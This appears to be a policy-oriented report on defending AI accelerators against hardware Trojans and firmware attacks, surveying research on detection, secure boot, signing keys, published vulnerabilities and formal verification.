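Factories add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to make transistors. The type of dopant determines how each region conducts. *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) showed that an adversary could disable parts of a circuit by changing only the dopants in a few existing transistors. A gate altered this way gives the same output whatever its input. The change adds no transistors or wires, so the chip looks normal on every wiring layer.

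Becker and colleagues applied this to a random number generator based on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Computers make encryption keys from such numbers, and each number from this generator should be one of 2<sup>128</sup> possibilities. The Trojan fixes most of the generator's internal state at values that only the attacker knows. In one test, they left 32 bits free, which reduced the possibilities to about 4.3 billion, few enough for an attacker to try them all on an ordinary computer. The output still looks random to anyone else, and it passed NIST's standard statistical tests.

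The generator also tests itself whenever it starts, by comparing a 32-bit checksum with a stored value. This test is good at finding manufacturing defects, but an attacker can choose fixed values that give the right checksum. Becker and colleagues calculated that finding such values would take only about two billion tries. If an accelerator's root of trust contained a generator altered in this way, the attacker could guess keys that everyone else considered safe.

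Their second Trojan leaked a secret key through the power consumption of an encryption circuit, while the circuit's output stayed correct. They tested both Trojans in layouts and simulations but did not manufacture either.

Yang and colleagues manufactured their Trojan, A2. It is a single added gate containing a capacitor, which takes a little electric charge from a nearby wire each time the wire switches. The charge normally leaks away, but if a program makes the wire switch often enough in a short time, the charge builds up until it flips the bit that determines whether a program has full control of the processor. A conventional digital version of the same trigger needed 91 cells.

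Yang and colleagues' attack worked in all ten chips they tested, at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C, and five ordinary benchmark programs did not trigger it. But they had prepared the layout themselves, so they already knew which wire and which bit to connect. A saboteur in a factory would have to work this out from the layout file, which Yang and colleagues thought difficult but possible. Their processor was a small open-source design on 65-nanometer technology, which was already old in 2016.

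### Counterfeits, a test port and a disputed board

The best-documented tampering outside laboratories is counterfeiting, usually done for money. Becker and colleagues mention the chip broker VisionTech, which US authorities charged in 2010 with selling fakes, many of them meant for critical systems, including train brakes, F-16 radar tracking and missile controls. The case shows that counterfeit chips can get far into military supply chains, though it is not evidence that anyone has delivered a Trojan that way.

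In 2012, Sergei Skorobogatov of Cambridge University and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs announced that they had found a backdoor in the ProASIC3, an FPGA with military uses made by Actel, an American company that Microsemi had bought. They had measured physical signals from the chip to extract a key that unlocked undocumented functions on its test port. They said someone with this key could bypass the customer's security settings, read out the configuration and change it. They believed the backdoor was deliberate.

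Microsemi replied that it had designed no feature for bypassing customers' security. It said the functions belonged to an internal facility for factory testing and failure analysis, which was disabled in every chip it shipped and which nobody could enter in a programmed chip without the customer's passcode. It also complained that the researchers had not given it enough detail to check their claims. The research contained no evidence that China was responsible, though some early news stories blamed it.

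Both sides therefore agreed that the chip had undocumented test functions, but disagreed about whether an outsider could reach them and why they were there. The question of access matters much more to a buyer. If Skorobogatov and Woods were right that an outsider could reach the functions, they were a backdoor, even if an engineer had added them only to make testing easier.

The other famous dispute concerns server assembly. In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Big Hack* reported that Chinese military operatives had arranged for factories to add tiny chips to server motherboards made for Supermicro, an American company. The article said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon, and that the chips let attackers into the servers through the management controller. It relied on 17 unnamed sources.

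Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's story in unusual detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Supermicro hired an outside firm to examine samples of its boards, and the firm found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by the story and published a longer one in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced an altered board.

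Such an attack is technically plausible. A few months after the article, the security researcher Trammell Hudson demonstrated a small implant of the same general kind on a Supermicro board. But the alleged implants supposedly reached dozens of companies, and after eight years at least one should have turned up. The claim remains unproven and is a poor basis for estimating how often such attacks happen.

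There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a hardware Trojan in an AI accelerator. Allegations about exported chips are a different matter, since they mostly concern features that the maker might have built in on purpose. Becker and colleagues wrote in 2013 that nobody had yet reported a hardware Trojan of any kind in practice. The lack of reports is some reason to think that such attacks are rare, and an adversary who can get in through firmware has little need to tamper with chips at the factory. But few buyers have taken an accelerator apart to look, and an intelligence service that found a Trojan might well keep it secret.

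### Testing, power measurements and equivalence checks

Factories test every chip for defects by feeding in signals and comparing the results with the expected ones. Software generates these signals to exercise as many gates as possible, but it works from the design, so it doesn't target gates that an adversary added later.

Testing every possible input to a chip would take too long. Suppose a Trojan activates only when one particular 64-bit number passes through the memory controller. There are about 18 billion billion such numbers, so a tester that tried a billion every second would need about 585 years to try them all. Real chips are even harder to test, because a trigger may depend on several events in the right order.

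A complicated trigger usually needs more circuitry, which makes it easier to find by other means. *Workshop on Enhancing Security of Devices and Components Across the Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Kuhn and colleagues, 2025) describes University of Maryland research that measures this trade-off by building many types of Trojan and trying to find them. The workshop concluded that testing alone is too limited, and that analysts also need to look at a chip's power use and performance.

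Extra circuits use power and may slow the signals around them. A laboratory can measure power use and signal timing in a chip it knows is clean, often called a golden chip, and then look for chips that differ. But even clean chips vary, and this normal variation hides small Trojans. According to Becker and colleagues, these methods typically miss Trojans smaller than a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the circuit. Each compute die in NVIDIA's Rubin GPU has roughly 168 billion transistors. A ten-thousandth of that is nearly 17 million, far more than an adversary would need.

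A2 shows how small the effects of tampering can be. In simulation, its trigger used at most half a microwatt, while the measured power of the whole chip fluctuated by about three microwatts in either direction. The trigger delayed the signal on the wire it was attached to by 1.2 trillionths of a second, or about 0.03 percent of a clock cycle.

A laboratory also has to know that its golden chip has no Trojan. It can measure a few chips and then take them apart to check. If they are clean, their measurements become the reference for all the others. But if every chip contains the Trojan and the laboratory misses it, the reference will include the Trojan too. Power measurements are therefore most useful when somebody has altered only some of the chips, especially by adding something as large as an extra die.

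Equivalence checking works on the design instead of the finished chip. A program compares two versions of a circuit and tries to prove that they give the same outputs for every possible input, including inputs testers would not think to try. Chip companies do this after steps such as translating code into gates. They also check that the layout matches the circuit in the list of gates. A checking program from a different supplier than the design tools has a good chance of exposing a corrupt design tool.

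The proof covers only the steps from the code to the layout file, so it cannot detect a malicious function already in the code or anything that happens in the factory. Most formal methods treat the design as abstract logic, and participants in the NIST workshop wanted tools that could analyze its physical form. A2 illustrates why they might want such tools, because its trigger is a slowly rising voltage, which a description made up of ones and zeros cannot represent.

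For an accelerator, only the maker has the design files these checks need, and its own staff might have planted the Trojan.

### Comparing a chip with its design files

Comparing a chip with its layout file should reveal changes made in the factory. Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested how well this works on four chips, one from each of the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometer manufacturing generations. They assumed that the design was trustworthy and that the risk of tampering came from manufacturing and transport.

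Most of the logic in a digital chip consists of standard cells, small ready-made gates from a library. The layout file gives the type and position of every cell. The blue team ground down the back of each chip, etched away the remaining silicon and photographed the lowest layer with a scanning electron microscope. Their software lined up thousands of photographs with the layout and cropped an image of each cell. To find replaced cells, it compared each image with another that had the same label. To find added cells, it looked for electrical contacts where the layout had only filler.

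In Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*, the red team could not alter existing chips, so it changed the design files instead, which creates the same kind of mismatch between the files and the chip. It made ten changes per chip, four that looked like added cells and six that looked like replacements, for a total of 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. The blue team did not know where the changes were.

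The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. It found all 16 additions, with 21 false alarms, and 21 of the 24 replacements. The three it missed were all on the 28-nanometer chip. Dorschel and colleagues later tried a different method on the same photographs and found every replacement, but only by accepting thousands of false alarms on one chip.

| Generation | Cells | Replacements found, Puschner and colleagues | False alarms | Replacements found, Dorschel and colleagues | False alarms |
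|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

Someone can check a false alarm by looking at a photograph, so a few hundred of them are not a great problem. Many came from dust and other debris, which affected 161 cells in the original study. On the 28-nanometer chip, a single hair could cover a whole row. Puschner and colleagues needed between 23 and 53 hours to photograph each chip and a few more to analyze the pictures. They thought better microscopes and software would probably improve the results.

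The red team had placed its changes at random, however. A real adversary would choose replacements that are hard to see.

### Gates that look alike

Dorschel and colleagues wanted to know whether the misses at 28 nanometers came from poor photographs or from the cells themselves. If poor photographs caused the misses, a laboratory could solve the problem by buying a better microscope.

The researchers described each type of cell by the positions of its vias, tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots. They combined up to 50 photographs of each type to remove most of the noise, then scored the similarity of every pair of cells that had the same width but different functions. A score of 1 means that all the dots match. The average was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older generations and 0.5 for the 28-nanometer one, so the newest cells resembled each other more even with most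 of the noise removed.

Five pairs matched completely at 28 nanometers, one each at 40 and 90, and none at 65. Nearly all the matching pairs had opposite functions. For example, some buffers, which pass their input on unchanged, had the same pattern of dots as some inverters, which reverse it. An adversary who swaps one for the other changes what the circuit does without moving any wires.

Dorschel and colleagues demonstrated such tampering on the layout of a small open-source processor, altering the circuit that decides whether a program may perform a restricted operation. Two swapped cells in the 28-nanometer version, or three in the 65-nanometer version, made the circuit always allow the operation. Software on such a processor could read secret keys or bypass the checks on the processor's firmware.

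These processors were never manufactured. Their Trojan had no trigger, so the processor would misbehave all the time, and someone would notice as soon as an ordinary program did something it should not have been able to do. A Trojan that stayed dormant until triggered would need many more changes, which would give inspectors more to find.

More elaborate microscopy can make dopants visible and could tell some of the lookalikes apart. It might also reveal Trojans like those of Becker and colleagues, who called them very close to invisible. But getting uniformly good images of this kind across a whole die would be expensive and difficult.

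Chip designers can avoid the lookalikes altogether, which is a much cheaper solution. When Dorschel and colleagues told the design software not to use the nine cell types in the five matching pairs at 28 nanometers, the processor's area grew by 0.013 percent and its power use by 0.022 percent. An adversary could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would no longer resemble any cell that belonged in the design. A government could reasonably ask an accelerator maker whether it does this. Few other protections against factory tampering cost almost nothing, although this one only helps if somebody then inspects the chips.

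### From test chips to accelerators

Photographing the roughly one square millimeter of logic on the 28-nanometer chip took about 36 hours. An accelerator's compute die is closer to 800 square millimeters. At the same speed, one microscope would need more than three years per die, and a Rubin GPU has two compute dies. A well-funded laboratory could run many microscopes in parallel or examine only the most sensitive parts, such as the root of trust. But an accelerator's features are much smaller than the 28-nanometer chip's, so the laboratory would need sharper images, and more of them to cover the same area.

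The number of false alarms also grows with the number of cells on the chip. At the false-alarm rate Dorschel and colleagues achieved on their 28-nanometer chip, the software would wrongly flag about 62,000 cells on a die with a billion standard cells. At ten seconds per cell, one person could check them all in about a month of full-time work.

Newer chips may contain more lookalike cells. Dorschel and colleagues expect this because tighter designs tend to be more regular, but their prediction is based on a single 28-nanometer library. Testing it would require examining the cells of a current process, which a factory could do from its own files in a few hours, without photographing anything.

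Neural networks can recognize cells and vias in images of a chip, but they cannot distinguish two cells that look the same in the image. One group of researchers puts protected training cells into the chip so that the network can learn what each type of cell looks like without a golden chip. Tracing the wires in the layers above is harder. Dorschel and colleagues describe it as an open research problem and cite work from November 2025 on making the training of such networks more stable. Their method used no machine learning and ran on a laptop.

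AI could make a bigger difference before manufacturing, when the evidence is text. MacDonald and colleagues built agents that already find accidental flaws in the design code of roots of trust. An agent that notices when a privilege check is missing by accident should also notice when someone has removed one on purpose. But a saboteur can run the same kind of agent and keep rewriting the malicious code until the agent no longer flags it, so the agents' success at finding accidental flaws may overstate how well they would detect sabotage.

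### How many chips to destroy

Taking a chip apart ruins it, so a buyer can inspect only a sample this way. X-ray and infrared imaging leave the chip intact, but infrared images are too coarse to check individual gates, and the X-ray methods that are sharp enough need a particle accelerator.

Suppose a government buys 100,000 accelerators and has an inspection method that always recognizes an altered chip but destroys every chip it inspects. If 1 percent of the chips are altered, the chance that *n* randomly chosen chips are all clean is about 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls below 5 percent at *n* = 299. Inspecting 299 chips therefore gives the government a 95 percent chance of catching at least one altered chip. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, the destroyed chips cost about $9 million.

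If only ten chips are altered, the same 299 samples have about a 3 percent chance of including at least one of them. To raise that chance back to 95 percent, the government would have to destroy about 25,900 chips, at a cost of $777 million. Each altered chip would then have a 74.1 percent chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance of missing all ten would be 0.741<sup>10</sup>, or 5 percent. If only one chip were altered, the government would have to destroy 95,000 of its 100,000 accelerators.

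| Altered chips among 100,000 | Samples needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| All | 1 |
| 1,000 | About 299 |
| 10 | About 25,900 |
| 1 | 95,000 |

Sampling works best against changes to the masks, because these affect every chip made with them, so one perfect inspection would be enough to find them. Real inspections are imperfect, and inspecting more chips does not necessarily make up for it. For example, if the adversary swapped two cells that look identical, the laboratory will miss the swap in every chip it inspects.

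Random sampling from the whole purchase is almost useless against someone who tampers with a few chips during shipping or assembly. The government can do better if it knows which chips an adversary would want to alter. Suppose 100 of the accelerators are going to a military command center and all ten altered chips are among them. Destroying 25 of those 100 gives the same 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip as destroying 25,900 from the whole purchase. The command center would have to order a third more accelerators than it needs, which a government might accept for its most important systems.

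It can also make targeting harder by waiting until all the chips have arrived and then deciding at random where each one goes. If ten of the 100,000 are altered and the command center gets 100 chips at random, the chance that it receives any of the ten is about 1 percent. This method doesn't require destroying any chips. Once assigned, the chips have to stay under guard, because an adversary who learns where they are going can still tamper with them on the way.

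## How firmware is started, updated and signed

The firmware a chip loads depends on secure boot, a chain of signature checks that begins with the permanent code in the chip's root of trust every time the chip starts. Taking a chip apart in a laboratory does not show what firmware it will load later. NSA's ASIC reports do not cover this firmware, so an accelerator buyer has to judge it from makers' documents, general standards and the record of published flaws.

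The maker signs firmware by calculating the file's hash and combining it with a secret signing key. The chip recalculates the hash from the file it received and uses the corresponding public key to check whether the signature matches that hash. Without the signing key, nobody can practically produce a valid signature for an altered file.

### How an NVIDIA GPU starts

In some H100 servers, the checks begin outside the GPU. If the board has a separate root-of-trust chip, that chip comes before everything inside the GPU, according to an answer on NVIDIA's developer forum under the heading *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*. Dell's instructions for updating such a chip use a file whose name includes "cec1736", a model number of the American company Microchip, so the first component that a buyer of NVIDIA's GPU relies on may be another company's product.

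The remaining checks happen inside the GPU. The Linux kernel documentation gives this sequence for Hopper and Blackwell GPUs:

1. The security processor starts from permanent code as soon as it has power and completes its own secure boot.
2. The driver, which runs on the server's CPU, waits until the security processor is ready.
3. The driver sends it the memory address of the next piece of firmware, along with a hash, a 3,072-bit RSA public key and a signature.
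4. The security processor checks the signature and starts that firmware.
5. The newly started firmware authenticates and launches a larger program, which manages the GPU.
6. The security processor tells the driver whether the start succeeded.

Ampere GPUs needed several programs running on different microcontrollers to do the same job, and the driver had to coordinate them. The newer sequence has fewer places where a mistake can occur.

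The public key arrives with the firmware, so an attacker could sign malicious firmware with their own key and send the matching public key with it. The chip therefore needs a permanent record of which public keys are genuine. The maker usually stores a hash of its public key in fuses, tiny links that the factory can burn once and nobody can restore. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) mentions a key fused onto the GPU, which presumably serves this purpose.

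The firmware starts out in the server's memory, where the server's software can change it at any moment. If the GPU checked the file there and then read it again to run it, an attacker who controlled the server could swap the file between the two reads. A well-designed chip first copies the file into memory that the server cannot reach, then checks and runs that copy. NVIDIA does not publish the GPU's permanent code, so a buyer cannot read it to confirm that the chip does this.

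Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that hardware stops anyone from changing the firmware between loading and the next reset, and conclude that the GPU will always run authenticated firmware. That conclusion holds only if the permanent code has no serious flaw. In 2018, security researchers disclosed such a flaw in the startup code of the Tegra X1, the NVIDIA chip in the Nintendo Switch game console. Someone with physical access to the console could send an oversized request over USB and run their own code before any signature check. NVIDIA corrected later chips but could not change the permanent code in the millions of consoles already sold.

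### An open root of trust

Caliptra is a root of trust that makes similar checks and that chipmakers can build into data-center CPUs, GPUs and TPUs. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started the project. CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware group, now hosts it and publishes the circuit design, permanent code and firmware for anyone to read.

According to the CHIPS Alliance documentation for Caliptra's permanent code, 384 bits of fuses hold a hash of the maker's public keys. The code hashes the keys that arrive with the firmware and rejects the firmware if the two hashes don't match.

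Other fuses let the maker cancel individual keys. There is one fuse for each of four elliptic-curve keys, 32 keys for the LMS signature method and four keys for the ML-DSA signature method. If someone steals a signing key, the maker can burn its fuse and sign with another key. Chips already in use need an update to burn the fuse, so a chip that stays offline will keep accepting the stolen key.

Anyone can review Caliptra, but reviewers may not find every flaw. Two NCC Group consultants spent 30 person-days reviewing its permanent code and firmware for Microsoft (NCC Group, 2023). The developers fixed everything the consultants reported, including one flaw the consultants found only when they returned to check the other fixes. MacDonald and colleagues later used AI agents to find more flaws in a group of projects that included Caliptra.

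Published code does not prove what is in a particular chip. A GPU maker could alter Caliptra's permanent code before building it into a chip, and a buyer could detect the change only by reading the code out of the silicon.

### Installing updates and blocking old versions

NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.1* gives about 85 minutes for updating the CPU tray of an AI server if the administrator updates its parts one after another, and 10.5 minutes for the GPU tray. The old firmware keeps running until the updated parts restart. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide* explains that the GPU tray needs a cold restart, and that the separate root-of-trust chips need someone to cut the power to the whole server. An administrator who checks only that the installation succeeded may therefore wrongly believe that a flaw is gone.

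Larger systems have more firmware to track. NVIDIA (2025) shows a version list with 33 entries for one compute tray of the GB200, a rack-sized system. Six of those entries are for separate root-of-trust chips.

Sometimes an administrator has to switch off one protection to update another. Dell found that the H100's root-of-trust update failed on one of its servers because the server's secure boot blocked the installer from accessing the hardware directly. Its solution was to disable secure boot, install the update and re-enable secure boot. An administrator who forgets the last step leaves the server less secure than before.

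A signature on old firmware remains valid, so the signature check alone does not stop an attacker from reinstalling a flawed version. NVIDIA describes the usual defense in its documentation for car chips. The chip stores a minimum version in fuses and refuses to start anything older. The maker raises the minimum after it fixes a serious flaw, and nobody can lower it.

Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-23301* lists 1.7.1 as the last Hopper GPU firmware version with a flaw that let an attacker set an unsafe level of debugging access. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that going back from version 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier is "not supported" for operators who use NVIDIA's confidential computing features. This probably means that the hardware blocks the downgrade, but it could mean only that NVIDIA won't help anyone who tries it.

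Caliptra has 128 bits of fuses for its firmware's security version. If each version increase burns one fuse and the maker raises the version four times a year, the fuses will last 32 years. Caliptra also has a fuse that turns the version check off, so a buyer should ask whether the maker has burned that fuse in the chips it sells.

Version counters prevent operators from returning to the earlier version that worked if new firmware crashes. They also prevent a government from going back to a version it paid a laboratory to examine.

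The same firmware can behave differently under different settings. Software can change some of these settings through the GPU's security processor, including those for confidential computing and the links between GPUs. The processor keeps one value for the current session and another that takes effect at the next start. An evaluator who records only the firmware version therefore misses some of what determines the GPU's behavior.

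### Protect, detect and recover

The main US guidance on starting, updating and signing firmware is NIST SP 800-193, *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), which applies to the firmware of a whole computer. It recommends that devices protect their firmware and important settings from unauthorized changes, detect any that happen anyway, and recover quickly and securely.

To protect its firmware, a device must authenticate every update and allow no other way to write to firmware memory. To detect corruption, it must check the firmware before running it. Recovery usually requires a second copy of the firmware, stored in memory that an attacker cannot alter through the main firmware.

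AMI's *Turn Your Platform into a Fortress of Resilience* points out that the protection rules cover GPUs, network controllers and management controllers as well as the main startup firmware. AMI sells server firmware, so it has a commercial interest in reading the rules this broadly, but an AI server would be poorly protected if they covered only the main startup firmware.

According to AMI, NIST calls a computer "resilient" only if all its critical devices meet all the guidelines. A GB200 tray would therefore fail if its management controller checked its updates but had no way to recover, even if the GPUs met every guideline.

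A recovery copy that is several years old may contain flaws that the maker has since fixed, and an attacker could damage the main copy to make the device use the old one. The version counter must therefore apply to both copies. NVIDIA instructs GB200 administrators to check the versions of both the primary and backup copies in the controller that manages the rack's power supplies.

SP 800-193 deals with unauthorized changes to firmware. A backdoor signed by the maker counts as an authorized change, so a server could run one and still follow every guideline in the document.

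### When the signature check fails

In 2020, researchers in Germany published Starbleed, a flaw in how Xilinx (now part of AMD) protected the configuration files of its 7-series FPGAs and the older Virtex-6. These chips decrypt the file with a secret key. The researchers altered an encrypted file so that the chip wrote the decrypted contents, a little at a time, to a place where they could read them. The key for authenticating the file was inside the encrypted part, so they could also forge a file that the chip accepted.

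The flaw was in the chips' circuits, so Xilinx could not fix it with an update. Owners could reduce the risk by restricting access to the port that loads the configuration, which an attacker needed to reach. A complete fix required replacing the chip with one from a newer FPGA family, which is rarely practical for equipment already in service.

In 2025, Google researchers showed that AMD processors would accept microcode that AMD had not signed. Microcode is firmware that controls how a processor carries out its instructions. AMD's signature check needed a hash function for which nobody can find two files with the same hash. AMD instead used a function that is secure only while its key is secret, and it chose an example key that NIST had published. The researchers demonstrated the flaw by making the processor's random number instruction return 4 every time.

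The flaw affected every generation of AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5. An attacker needed administrator control of the machine to exploit it, but some features of these processors are supposed to protect customers from an attacker with that control. AMD replaced the faulty check through updates, which server makers then had to pass on to their customers.

Both designs used reputable ciphers, but the designers made mistakes in combining them, and neither failure required a stolen key. A product description that lists RSA-3072 and SHA-384 is therefore weak evidence that the check works, and an outside reviewer needs to see the details.

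### When the signed firmware is flawed

Most attacks don't need to defeat the signature check, because properly signed firmware contains enough flaws to exploit. In March 2025, AMI fixed one such flaw, CVE-2024-54085, in the firmware it supplies for many companies' management controllers. Someone who could reach the controller over a network could become its administrator without a password. The flaw received a severity score of 10 out of 10.

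The security company Eclypsium, which found the flaw, confirmed it in HPE's Cray XD670, a server that holds eight NVIDIA GPUs. In June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to have used. Each server maker had to include AMI's fix in its own update, which each server owner then had to install.

NVIDIA's GPU trays also have a management controller, which has twice had a related problem. The UAE Cyber Security Council warned in March 2025 that an administrator of a Hopper server's main management controller could also take over the GPU tray's controller, then run code and tamper with data. NVIDIA fixed this in version 1.6.0. In September, GCVE (2025) recorded a flaw with much the same effect in early firmware for the newer GB200, GB300 and B300.

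These flaws are more serious in combination. On a Hopper server with both AMI's flaw and the first of NVIDIA's, an attacker could in principle go from the network to the main management controller and from there to the GPU tray. The GPU would still refuse firmware without NVIDIA's signature. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, a GPU in confidential mode also lets the management controller see only basic information about the GPU's health. But the attacker could turn the GPUs off, and Nertney and Mandakolathur say that confidential mode does not address denial of service or sophisticated physical attacks.

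Weak passwords make the first step even easier. NVIDIA's GB200 guide includes a password in its command for creating the administrator's account, so anyone who copies the command unchanged will have a published password.

Other advisories from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern settings and debugging features that the firmware should have locked:

- One of the Hopper flaws let an ordinary customer with access to a GPU write to a setting that should have been off limits, and so put the GPU out of action. This matters to cloud companies, whose customers may be strangers.
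- The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-23302 Detail* describes an unsafe debugging setting in another component of NVIDIA's GPU servers, the LS10, with the same possible effect as the one in the GPU.
- Cybersecurity Help's *Hardware Internal or Debug Modes Allow Override of Locks* (2026) covers a flaw in a B300 microcontroller that a remote administrator could use to disrupt service. The B300 microcontroller was among the products in NVIDIA's security updates of March 24, 2026, as AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Megatron LM) Products March 2026 Security Update Advisory* (2026) shows.
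- INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47626* (2026) describes a more serious flaw in the startup firmware of the DGX Spark, NVIDIA's desktop AI computer. A privileged attacker could run code and tamper with data. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-47626* lists versions before 1.110.13 as vulnerable.

A published list of fixed flaws is partly a good sign, because it shows that someone is looking for them. NVIDIA reports that its security team examined a management controller's firmware without the source code, found 18 flaws and wrote working attacks for nine of them. A maker that publishes no advisories may have nobody doing this work.

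### Who holds the signing key

An update is the only practical way to repair most of these flaws in servers already in use. Updates also let whoever holds the signing key change the firmware on every chip that accepts that key. A factory saboteur has to alter chips before they ship, but someone who steals the key can sign malicious firmware years later for chips that passed every inspection.

Makers usually keep signing keys in hardware security modules, devices that sign files but never release the key. A careful maker requires several people to approve each signature, keeps test keys separate from production keys and records everything it signs. These steps make the key hard to steal, but someone who breaks into the system that prepares firmware for signing can get a valid signature without it.

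Computer companies have had such keys stolen. In 2023, criminals published files stolen from the computer maker MSI, including private keys used to sign the startup firmware of many of its computers. The record that matches those keys was set in fuses in the processors, so MSI could not replace it with an update. Hackers stole two certificates for signing Windows drivers from NVIDIA in 2022, and criminals soon used them to sign malware. Those certificates were not keys for GPU firmware, and there is no public evidence that anyone has stolen a GPU firmware key from NVIDIA.

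Someone with the right signing key can also unlock a device's debugging functions without changing its firmware. NVIDIA's GB200 guide mentions debug tokens, which in systems of this kind are signed files that unlock these functions. After using one, the operator has to remove it and reset the stored data of both management controllers and the CPU. A buyer should ask who can issue these tokens and whether the GPU's owner can see that someone has used one.

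The maker's government may also be able to order it to sign firmware that contains a backdoor. The maker could write the firmware to activate only on chips with particular serial numbers, then send it to one customer. Other customers couldn't find the backdoor by examining their own updates, because they would never receive a copy.

### Checking what the firmware does

A government that doesn't want to rely on the maker's signature alone can have reviewers read the source code. But the chip runs compiled code, so the reviewers also need to know that this code came from the source they read. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets the same file, bit for bit. The reviewers can then compile the source themselves and check that their file matches the maker's, apart from the signature, which only the maker can produce.

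This would expose a maker that showed reviewers one program and shipped another. It would also expose an intruder who altered the firmware on the maker's build computer, unless the intruder had also corrupted the compiler that the reviewers use. It would not expose a backdoor that reviewers fail to recognize in the source code. Buyers of NVIDIA's GPUs generally cannot do this, because NVIDIA distributes the GPU's management firmware only in compiled form.

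Requiring the owner's signature as well as the maker's would give the owner more control over the firmware. According to CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra has fuses for a hash of the owner's public key as well as the maker's. A chip set up this way starts only if both the maker and the owner have signed the firmware, so neither the maker nor a thief with the maker's key can change the firmware alone. An independent laboratory could hold the owner's key for a government that has no chip experts.

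Co-signing delays security fixes until the second party signs them, and an owner that loses its key may not be able to update its chips at all. If the second party signs whatever the maker sends, its signature adds little more than a record of what it received. That record still has some value, because a maker that wanted to target one customer would have to give evidence of it to someone outside the company.

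A public log of signed firmware could protect many buyers at once. The maker would add the hash of every signed version to a list from which nobody can delete entries, and the chip or its owner would reject any version that wasn't on it. The maker could still sign malicious firmware, but would have to list its hash publicly for the firmware to be accepted.

The choice of programming language affects how likely firmware is to contain accidental flaws. In C, the traditional language for firmware, a small mistake can let a program read or write memory that belongs to something else. Rust prevents most such mistakes. Caliptra's developers use Rust, and NVIDIA (2026) used it for the new Linux driver code that runs on the CPU and communicates with the GPU's security processor. For some of the security firmware inside its chips, NVIDIA uses SPARK, a language that lets programmers prove properties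 of their code.

Rust would not have prevented the old Caliptra flaw in which the firmware accepted commands without checking the sender's privileges. The code handled memory correctly, but its developers had left out the privilege check.

### What a proof covers

Formal proof is more thorough than review because it covers every possible input within stated limits. It used to take experts years, so it was used only for small, very important programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

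The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many random inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project automatically turned these tests into formal statements that no input up to 64 megabytes causes a crash. Claude then had to prove these statements. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, far too long for people to read, but a program called a proof checker can check them. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed.

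Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter much if an AI model sometimes produces nonsense, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. People have to trust the checker, which is small, rather than the model.

Two features of the project are promising for accelerators. Claude proved properties of the compiled code, so a corrupt compiler could not introduce a crash without invalidating the proof. The code was also written for RISC-V, an open instruction set that the H100's security and management processors use, according to the answer on NVIDIA's forum. In principle, a maker could send a proof with each firmware release, and the buyer could check it against the compiled file without trusting the maker or seeing the source code.

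The buyer would still have to check what the proof establishes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the guarantees apply only to 239 entry points to the libraries, within a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. Firmware is also harder to model than these libraries, because it controls hardware directly and other processors may change the memory it uses while it runs.

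More importantly, a program can be malicious without crashing. If an accelerator's firmware contained a command that copied a customer's data to the network when it received a certain number, a proof that the firmware never crashes would still be valid, and the backdoor would still work. To exclude the backdoor, someone has to write down a stronger rule, such as that no command may move one customer's data into memory that another customer can read. Claude did prove one result of this stronger kind, that the Linux kernel's version of the compression program zlib follows its published specification. But that proof relied on a precise specification, which outsiders don't have for GPU firmware.

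A proof also assumes that the chip behaves as modeled, so it does not cover a hardware Trojan, a voltage change that makes the processor skip an instruction, or a secret that leaks through power use. It applies to one exact file, so the maker needs a new proof for each update. A proof that takes years is useless for firmware that changes every few months, but AI has made proving each update much more realistic.

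### Signatures that resist quantum computers

A large enough quantum computer could work out a private RSA or elliptic-curve signing key from the public key, allowing an attacker to sign firmware for every chip that accepts that key. A forged signature is useful only while a chip still accepts it, unlike encrypted messages, which an attacker can record now and decrypt later. Switching firmware to quantum-resistant signatures is still urgent because the code that checks signatures may be permanent, and chips sold today will be in use for years.

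The replacement methods have larger keys or signatures, and LMS has an unusual restriction:

| Method | Public key | Signature | Resists known quantum attacks | Signatures per key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-3072 | About 384 bytes | 384 bytes | No | No practical limit |
| Elliptic curve, P-384 | 96 bytes | 96 bytes | No | No practical limit |
| LMS, a common setting | 48 bytes | 1,620 bytes | Yes | 32,768 |
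| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | Yes | No practical limit |

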